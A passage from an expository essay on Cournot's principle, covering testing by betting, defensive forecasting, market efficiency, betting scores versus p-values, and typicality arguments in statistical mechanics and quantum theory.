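A forecaster can always keep one known betting strategy from making money, as long as the number of tickets it buys changes continuously with the forecast. If there is a forecast at which the strategy would buy no tickets, the forecaster announces it. If the strategy would buy at every price, the forecaster says 1, since a ticket that costs 1 can't make a profit. If it would sell at every price, the forecaster says 0. Shafer calls this "defensive forecasting". When the strategy tests calibration, the forecasts come out well calibrated whatever the weather.

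This result is useful for making forecasts, but it means we can conclude less when a forecaster passes a test. The forecaster may know nothing about the weather and only be correcting earlier discrepancies. Shafer regards such forecasts as descriptions of the past rather than predictions. A forecaster gives better evidence of insight by withstanding a strategy they could not prepare for.

### Market efficiency

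Financial markets are a natural application because their prices are real betting offers. An investor can buy a share at the opening price and sell it at the closing price. Economists who say that a market is efficient often mean that nobody can expect to make money from publicly available information without taking undue risk. Shafer replaces this with the betting form of Cournot's principle: an investor who never risks bankruptcy will not multiply the starting capital by a large factor.

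The standard efficient-markets hypothesis also includes the claim that prices are expected values under a probability distribution that changes only with new information. Shafer thinks that combining these claims has led economists to talk past each other. Some, such as Burton Malkiel, count the failure of trading strategies as support for the hypothesis, while others, such as Robert Shiller, count price changes that do not reflect new information as evidence against it. Both observations can be correct. It is also unclear whose distribution this is. Paul Samuelson, who helped bring martingales into economics in 1965, asked in whose minds the probabilities were supposed to exist but did not answer.

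The betting form alone explains the well-known fact that share prices typically change about 16 times as much in a year as in a day. Sixteen is roughly the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year. The usual explanation treats daily changes as random and uncorrelated, so that their variances add. Shafer instead compares the sum of the squared daily changes with the square of the largest move away from the starting price, both of which anyone can calculate from the prices. He argues that the two should be of similar size, because otherwise an investor could get rich.

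Suppose the investor is sure that the sum of squared daily changes will not exceed E. Each day, the investor holds 2(y − y₀)/E shares, where y is the current price and y₀ the starting price, and so buys after rises and sells short after falls. The capital is then

1 + [(y − y₀)² − sum of squared changes so far]/E.

The capital can't become negative, and if (y − y₀)² ever reaches some larger number D, the capital is at least D/E. This is the coin strategy with price changes in place of tosses. An investor who does the opposite makes money when prices swing back and forth without moving far from where they started. An investor who divides the money between the two strategies can profit from a large discrepancy in either direction.

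These calculations ignore trading costs, and the investor has to guess the limits D and E in advance. Market growth over long periods would also refute the principle if it were taken literally. The Dow Jones average rose from about 41 in 1896 to more than 10,000 in 1999, so anyone who held the index throughout would have multiplied their money by more than 240 without borrowing. The principle is more plausible as the claim that nobody will do far better than the market as a whole, with capital measured in units of an index.

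Individual success stories don't refute even this version. If all prices were fair in the sense of Ville's theorem, as many as one investor in a hundred could still multiply their capital by 100 through luck. A success counts against the market only if we chose the investor or the strategy before seeing the results.

The principle also implies much less than many people mean by efficiency. Shafer points out that prices nobody can beat could still be wrong by a factor of 2, 3 or 10, and could go through long, slow swings unrelated to any information. Defensive forecasting makes it plausible that speculators can remove the easy profits, but it gives no reason to think that the resulting prices direct capital to the best projects.

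### Choosing a strategy

A bettor can be right that a model is false and still lose money by choosing the wrong strategy. The table below gives the final capital for three strategies against a fair coin. Ville's strategy, from his 1955 account, divides the whole capital between heads and tails before each toss. After h heads in n tosses, it bets the fraction (h + 1)/(n + 2) of the capital on heads, which is the probability that de Finetti's person with a uniform F would assign to heads.

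| Strategy | 60 heads in 100 tosses | 120 heads in 200 tosses | 5,200 heads in 10,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet as if heads had probability 0.6 | 7.5 | 56 | 4 × 10⁻⁵⁴ |
| Bet as if heads had probability 0.52 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 3,000 |
| Ville's strategy | 0.91 | 4.9 | 37 |

An ordinary test rejects the fair-coin model after 5,200 heads in 10,000 tosses, with a p-value of 0.00007. But someone who bet against the model as if the probability of heads were 0.6 would have lost practically everything, because this record is far less probable under 0.6 than under a fair coin. The loss shows only that the bettor chose a poor alternative, not that the coin is fair.

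Averaging strategies reduces the risk. A bettor who splits the capital equally between the first two strategies in the table still ends with about 1,500 after 5,200 heads. Ville's strategy spreads the capital over every possible bias, so the bettor does not have to guess the bias but earns less than with a good guess.

Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, argues that researchers also need a reason, connected with the aims of their study, for preferring one betting score to all the other mathematical possibilities, and examples in which the model's other assumptions are also uncertain. This is fair, but Shafer would reply that ordinary tests involve a similar choice that is easier to overlook. In one of his examples, a measurement has a standard deviation of 10, and its mean is 0 under the model and 37 under the alternative. The result, 16.5, is significant at the 5% level in an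 ordinary test, although it is closer to 0 than to 37. The bet based on the two hypotheses gives a score of 0.48, slightly in favour of the model.

### The cost in evidence

Betting scores usually require more data than ordinary tests to reach the same level. With 90 heads in 150 tosses, the probability of at least that many heads from a fair coin is just under 0.01, but the bettor who assumed 0.6 has a score of only about 20. If heads continue to make up 60% of the tosses, the score reaches 100, which corresponds to a probability of 0.01, after about 230 tosses.

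A p-value of exactly 0.01 earns a score of 100 only if the bettor chose 0.01 as the cutoff before seeing the result. Shafer therefore discounts p-values, and his favourite rule converts a p-value p into the score 1/√p − 1. He admits that he likes it only because it is easy to remember and calculate. Greenland finds it "most unnatural" and prefers the negative natural logarithm of p, which is also a valid score. For p = 0.005, Shafer's rule gives 13.1 and Greenland's gives 5.3.

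Converting a p-value to a betting score and back loses evidence. In *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"*, Vovk (2020) starts with a p-value of 0.5% and converts it to a score of 13.14 by Shafer's rule. The best general way to convert back is to divide 1 by the score, which gives 7.6%, so a highly significant result is no longer significant even at the 5% level. Vovk concludes that the two methods should complement each other. P-values often depend less on the exact alternative, while betting scores are easier to combine.

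If we will toss the coin exactly 150 times and analyse the results once, the ordinary test uses the data more efficiently. If we may stop early, continue later or hand the experiment to someone else, the ordinary test's error rate no longer holds. The betting test's error rate still does, so it seems worth the extra tosses.

### Is "will not grow rich" any clearer?

When the probability model is complete, Ville's theorem makes the two forms of the principle equivalent, so the old objection applies to both. Von Kries could say that a gambler's success is no more unlikely than other unlikely things. Shafer accepts that the bettor may have been lucky. He considers it an advantage that a betting score makes this obvious, since everyone knows that gamblers sometimes win, while people can mistake a p-value of 0.001 for proof.

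We can overlook the requirement to specify an improbable event before the trial. Betting makes this requirement clearer, because nobody can place a bet after the result is known. It also replaces a yes-or-no verdict with an amount, the factor by which a strategy multiplied its capital. But we still need a judgement to get from "this strategy multiplied its capital by 1,000" to "the forecaster is unreliable", and that judgement has the same role as Cournot's principle.

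In the magazine *ERCIM News*, Shafer stresses that the bets are imaginary. Nobody has to own the money or find a bookmaker, but the bettor must declare each bet before seeing the outcome. Shafer sets no fixed score for discrediting a forecaster, writing "It depends." Cautious bets by an expert over many rounds are more persuasive than one careless bet that happens to win. Having no fixed threshold makes the judgement explicit, but people who agree on the score can still reach different conclusions about the forecaster.

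The article also extends testing to several forecasters at once. If we bet against each of them and multiply every stake by a large factor, our total stake also grows by a large factor, so we have discredited them all. We can therefore reject a family of models, such as those in which a coin's probability of heads is at most ½, by betting separately against each member.

For predictions, Shafer offers "Cournot's principle, disciplined", which lets us predict that a forecaster who has consistently withstood certain betting strategies will withstand a similar one. To justify a prediction, we need a record of similar tests as well as a small probability, and we have to assume that the future will resemble the past. This version gives us more reason to trust a well-tested model than a newly invented one, whereas the original principle does not distinguish between them.

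Much depends on what counts as "similar", though, and the failure of some strategies is weak evidence. Suppose a forecaster badly underestimates the risk of a market crash, which actually happens about once in ten years. A strategy that pays off only in a crash will lose money in about nine years out of ten. After several quiet years, the forecaster has withstood this strategy consistently, but the prediction that there will be no crash next year is not much safer than before.

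The mathematician Nick Bingham welcomed the game-theoretic approach but objected to early claims that it could do everything measure theory does. In *Response to Nick Bingham's comments on an early draft of our book* (2001), Shafer and Vovk still defend games as the better foundation for probability, but they agree that games add "little or nothing" to many applications far removed from gambling, including important ones in physics.

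## Physics: laws that hold for almost all initial states

When we remove the wall that keeps a gas in the left half of a box, the gas spreads through the whole box, and nobody has ever seen it go back by itself. But the laws governing the molecules work equally well in reverse, so they allow it to. Ludwig Boltzmann explained why it doesn't by comparing how many arrangements of the molecules lead to each result. This is probably the best case for Cournot's principle, because the probability of the gas going back is so small that it hardly matters where we put the threshold.

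### Boltzmann's argument

The exact state of a gas consists of the position and velocity of every molecule. Physicists represent it as a single point in phase space, which has six dimensions for each molecule. There are infinitely many such points, so physicists compare volumes instead of counting states. Restricting one molecule to the left half of the box halves the volume, so the states with all N molecules there occupy 2⁻ᴺ of the volume of all states with the same energy.

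For 100 molecules the share is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, the same as the probability of a hundred heads in a row. For the 10²⁰ molecules in about four cubic centimetres of air, the share has some 30 billion billion zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. Nearly all the remaining states look alike to us, with the gas spread evenly through the box.

Boltzmann wrote in 1872 that a gas must approach this even state. Josef Loschmidt objected in 1876 that if we reversed every molecule's velocity after the gas had spread, the gas would return to where it started. In 1877 Boltzmann therefore claimed only that vastly more initial states lead to an even distribution than to an uneven one. Loschmidt's states are rare because the laws of motion preserve volume in phase space. The states from which the gas will be in the left half after one hour have exactly the same volume as the states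 in which it is already there, so their share is also 2⁻ᴺ.

Ernst Zermelo later objected that, by a theorem of Poincaré's, almost every gas that starts in the left half will eventually return there. Goldstein, in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, quotes Boltzmann's reply that Zermelo was like a dice player who calculates that a thousand ones in a row have a positive probability, and concludes that the dice must be loaded because this has never happened. The probability of a thousand ones is about 10⁻⁷⁷⁸. The wait for the gas to return is far longer than the wait for such a run, and has roughly 10²⁰ digits whether we count in seconds or in years.

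### Why the motion matters

These volumes don't yet explain why a gas that starts in the left half spreads out. Such a gas is already in one of the exceptional states, and the states from which it doesn't spread could be a small share of all states but a large share of the exceptional ones. If we leave the wall in place, the states with every molecule on the left still make up 2⁻ᴺ of all states, but none of them leads to spreading.

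Frigg (2010), in *Why Typicality Does Not Explain the Approach to Equilibrium*, objects to Goldstein's claim that the motion would have to be "ridiculously special" for the gas not to spread. He argues that we need to know which kinds of motion are special, and that we can't find this out by comparing volumes. He also points out that Boltzmann's proof that the even state has the largest volume applies only to molecules that exert no forces on each other.

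We can fill the gap for such molecules. Each one bounces between the walls at its own speed, and after long enough it is on the right side for about half of its possible starting positions and velocities. The molecules move independently, so Bernoulli's theorem applies, and nearly all initial states with the molecules in the left half lead to an even distribution. The same result is very plausible for realistic gases with collisions, but Dürr and Struyve (2019) say in *Typicality in the foundations of statistical physics and Born's rule* that it is famously hard to prove.

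The argument also needs a conditional form of Cournot's principle, because the usual form would predict that the gas does not start in the left half. Galvan states the conditional form separately. If A happens, and P(A and B)/P(A) is very close to 1, then we can be practically certain that B will happen too. Here A is "the gas starts on the left" and B is "it spreads". Galvan leaves open whether the conditional form follows from the usual one.

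### Explaining by typicality

Physicists and philosophers now call this kind of argument typicality reasoning. An event is typical if its share of all possible cases is very close to 1, and Goldstein considers a behaviour explained if it occurs for typical initial states. He thinks the shares have no other use, so that the difference between a share of ½ and a share of ¾ means nothing.

Dürr and Struyve apply the idea to a coin-tossing machine whose exact initial state determines every result. Saying that heads has probability ½ then means that about half the tosses land heads for nearly all initial states, measured by volume. Deriving this from the mechanics of the machine would remove the need to postulate independence, but the derivation is far from easy.

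In *The History of Moral Certainty as the Pre-History of Typicality*, Mario Hubert calls Bernoulli's moral certainty "the epistemic counterpart of typicality". Moral certainty concerns how sure a person may be, and typicality concerns how many of the physical possibilities share a property. Connecting them takes a further principle. Hubert mentions the philosopher Isaac Wilhelm's "Typical Principle", which is much like Cournot's and under which we should believe what is typical unless we have further information that undermines it. Dürr and Struyve cite Cournot directly and paraphrase him as saying that we should concern ourselves only with typical events.

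People use Cournot's principle to predict an event they have named in advance, whereas physicists mostly use typicality to explain known phenomena, such as the spreading of gases. Since physicists can't name these in advance, Goldstein instead requires that people could have agreed on how to measure shares of initial states before they considered the phenomenon. This is enough for gases, because anyone who suspects that the explanation was made to fit can test it on another gas.

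We can't do this for the universe as a whole. If its initial state determined everything since, there has been only one trial. The strong form of Cournot's principle can handle a single trial. But Goldstein reports an estimate by Roger Penrose that the states in which our universe could have begun make up one part in a number with about 10¹²³ digits. Taken at face value, the principle implies that our universe did not begin in any of those states.

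Richard Feynman proposed adding the special beginning to the laws of physics as a further hypothesis. We then ask only what is typical among universes that began like ours, which is the conditional form again. This seems reasonable, since we have independent evidence about the early universe. But it leaves the most improbable event in the account, the beginning itself, without an explanation based on typicality. Goldstein hopes the beginning will turn out to be natural, because matter spread evenly through space is a simple arrangement and, once gravity is taken into account, a very rare one.

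### Which measure?

Calling a set of states a "tiny share" requires a way of measuring sets of states. Goldstein favours volume because the laws of motion preserve it, so what is typical now remains typical later. Frigg answers that, for a particular system, other measures may have this property too. Volume is the only measure that every possible law of the relevant kind preserves, but the universe has only one set of laws, and it is unclear why the other possible laws should matter.

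Another defence is that the choice hardly matters, because many measures agree about which sets are tiny. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues this way about a Galton board, in which balls fall through rows of pins. In an idealised, infinitely long board, the exceptional initial states have volume zero, and they also have measure zero under every measure that is *absolutely continuous* with respect to volume. (This means that it assigns zero to every set of volume zero.)

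In a real gas the exceptional states have a positive volume, so we need a different argument. Suppose a rival measure assigns no set of states more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times its volume. For our four cubic centimetres of air, the share of states with all the molecules in the left half then loses at most 1,000 of the 30 billion billion zeros after its decimal point. So the defence works very well against measures that differ from volume by any ordinary factor.

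This argument doesn't work against a measure that differs a little for every molecule. Suppose we give the left half of the box nine times the weight of the right for each molecule. The states with all N molecules on the left still have a tiny share of the total, 0.9ᴺ. But nearly all states, by this measure, have about 90% of the molecules on the left rather than an even spread. This measure is absolutely continuous too. We reject it because gases don't look like that, which suggests that the measure is part of the hypothesis we are testing rather than something we can settle beforehand.

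### Every state is exceptional in some respect

A gas cannot be typical in every respect, just as a sequence of coin tosses cannot avoid every improbable event. For any exact state x, the property "not being in state x" is typical, but a gas in state x lacks it. Frigg discusses a similar example by Jos Uffink. The path a gas follows through phase space has volume zero, so almost all states lie off the path, yet the gas never leaves it.

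The solution is to consider only certain properties, and in physics the obvious ones are those that people can observe, such as density and temperature. The list of properties can be extremely long. With 10²⁰ molecules, the share of states in which the left half holds less than 49% or more than 51% of the gas, written as a decimal, begins with more than eight million billion zeros. There are 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible books of a million characters in an alphabet of 100. If each book defined a property whose exceptions were as rare as these, then by the bound mε the share of states that are exceptional in at least one respect would still begin with more than eight million billion zeros.

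Almost no exact state has a description that short, so this is the same restriction to simple events that worked for long series of tosses. It works better here because the choice of programming language and the exact length of the descriptions don't matter, whereas they do for a statistician working with a p-value of 0.001.

### Bohmian mechanics

In ordinary quantum mechanics, the Born rule gives the probability density for finding a particle in a given place as |ψ|², where ψ is the particle's wave function. Most physicists treat this rule as a basic postulate. Bohmian mechanics, which Louis de Broglie proposed in the 1920s and David Bohm revived in 1952, is deterministic. Every particle always has a definite position, and the wave function determines how it moves. The theory's supporters therefore have to explain why observed frequencies follow the Born rule.

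In 1992, Detlef Dürr, Sheldon Goldstein and Nino Zanghì gave an explanation based on typical initial conditions. Valentini (2019), in *Foundations of statistical mechanics and the status of the Born rule*, illustrates it with a universe made of many separate particles that all have the same wave function. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and that |ψ|² gives 0.8 to one box and 0.2 to another of the same size. The wave function of the universe, Ψ, is the product of the individual ones, so |Ψ|² is a product measure. By Bernoulli's theorem, nearly all initial arrangements, measured by |Ψ|², have about 8,000 particles in the first box.

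Valentini thinks this is circular, because it assumes the Born rule for the universe to derive it for the parts. If we measure arrangements by |Ψ|⁴ instead, and ψ is constant within each box, the weights become 0.64 and 0.04, a ratio of 16 to 1, so a typical universe has about 9,400 particles in the first box.

Dürr and Struyve prefer |Ψ|² because the motion preserves its form, as it preserves volume for a gas, and under reasonable conditions no other measure has this property. Valentini replies that a convenient fact about how a measure changes later can't determine where the particles started. Dürr and Struyve also note that every measure that is absolutely continuous with respect to |Ψ|² gives the same result. Valentini answers that |Ψ|⁴ is not absolutely continuous in this sense once the number of particles goes to infinity. The example with 10,000 particles already shows that absolute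 continuity doesn't settle the matter, since |Ψ|⁴ is absolutely continuous there and still gives the wrong frequency.

Valentini proposes that the early universe may have violated the Born rule, and that the particles' motion has since mixed them into agreement with it. Computer simulations show this mixing, and he has looked for traces of the earlier state in the microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang, so far without a clear result. Dürr and Struyve object that some initial arrangements never mix, so he too has to say that most do. They are right that he can't avoid typicality, but he can begin from a wider range of measures, so his explanation depends less on choosing the right one.

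The charge of circularity seems fair if |Ψ|² is supposed to explain the Born rule without prior assumptions, but it is less damaging if we treat |Ψ|² as a hypothesis about the initial state. We can then use Cournot's principle to predict about 8,000 particles in the first box, and a count of 9,400 would refute the hypothesis.

### A quantum version of the principle

Galvan also gives particles definite positions but does not specify their exact paths. He starts with a wave function split between two sealed boxes and assumes that if we later find the particle in one box, it was there all along, which standard quantum mechanics doesn't imply. His "quantum Cournot principle" generalises this assumption. When a wave function splits into parts that don't overlap, the particle stays with one of them.

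A principle that linked probability directly to frequency could not serve this purpose. It would still face Galvan's objection that it doesn't specify how many trials are enough. It also could not explain, as Galvan wants to, why a single large object follows a nearly classical path, because a single path has no frequency. Cournot's principle also doesn't use the rule that probabilities add, which helps because Galvan's quantum measure doesn't satisfy it. *Nonprobabilistic typicality with application to quantum mechanics* adds that this approach involves far fewer untestable claims about microscopic paths than Bohmian mechanics does. However, it leaves those paths largely undetermined.

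### When every outcome occurs

In the many-worlds interpretation, which grew out of Hugh Everett's 1957 work, every possible outcome of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. After 10,000 measurements with two possible results, every sequence of results has a branch, including those in which every result is the same. So under this interpretation, the strong form of Cournot's principle is false of the universe as a whole.

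Everett asked instead what the memory of a "typical" observer would contain, and compared this with statistical mechanics. Again the answer depends on the measure. If a measurement whose two results have Born probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 is repeated 10,000 times, and we count all branches equally, most branches contain about 5,000 of each result. If we weight the branches by |ψ|², nearly all the weight belongs to those with about 8,000 of the first result, which is what experimenters find.

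If an observer restates the strong form before the measurements as "I will not find myself in an exceptional branch", some of the observer's successors will find that it was wrong, because there are successors in every branch. In the lottery where people had named every combination, each of them could at least hope that the wrong prediction would be somebody else's. Typicality is easier to keep because it already allows for exceptions. But observers still can't use it to decide what to expect for themselves unless they add that their own branch will be typical, and it is hard to say what that means when they will be in every branch.

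Some approaches based on whole histories have the opposite problem, because the principle can exclude every history. In quantum measure theory, the measure of a set of paths to the same point is the square of the sum of their amplitudes, which can cancel. Suppose a particle can reach a point through three slits, with amplitudes 1, −1 and 1. The first two paths together have measure (1 − 1)² = 0, and so do the last two, but all three together have measure 1. If we rule out every event of measure zero, the particle can't have used any of the slits, even though it can reach the point. *Quantum Measure Theory* (Ghazi-Tabatabai 2009) describes an experiment, feasible in principle, in which this reasoning rules out every history.

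Ghazi-Tabatabai and Wallden (2009), in *Dynamics & Predictions in the Co-Event Interpretation*, tried to keep a literal strong form of Cournot's principle by treating assignments of "true" and "false" to events, rather than single histories, as what is real. This failed even for an ordinary coin. With a threshold of 1/1000 and 1,000 tosses, some of their assignments make both "at most 450 heads" and "more than 450 heads" false. They settled for ruling out one improbable event per experiment, named beforehand. This is enough to test the theory in a laboratory, but they wanted a description of the world that didn't depend on anyone choosing an event.
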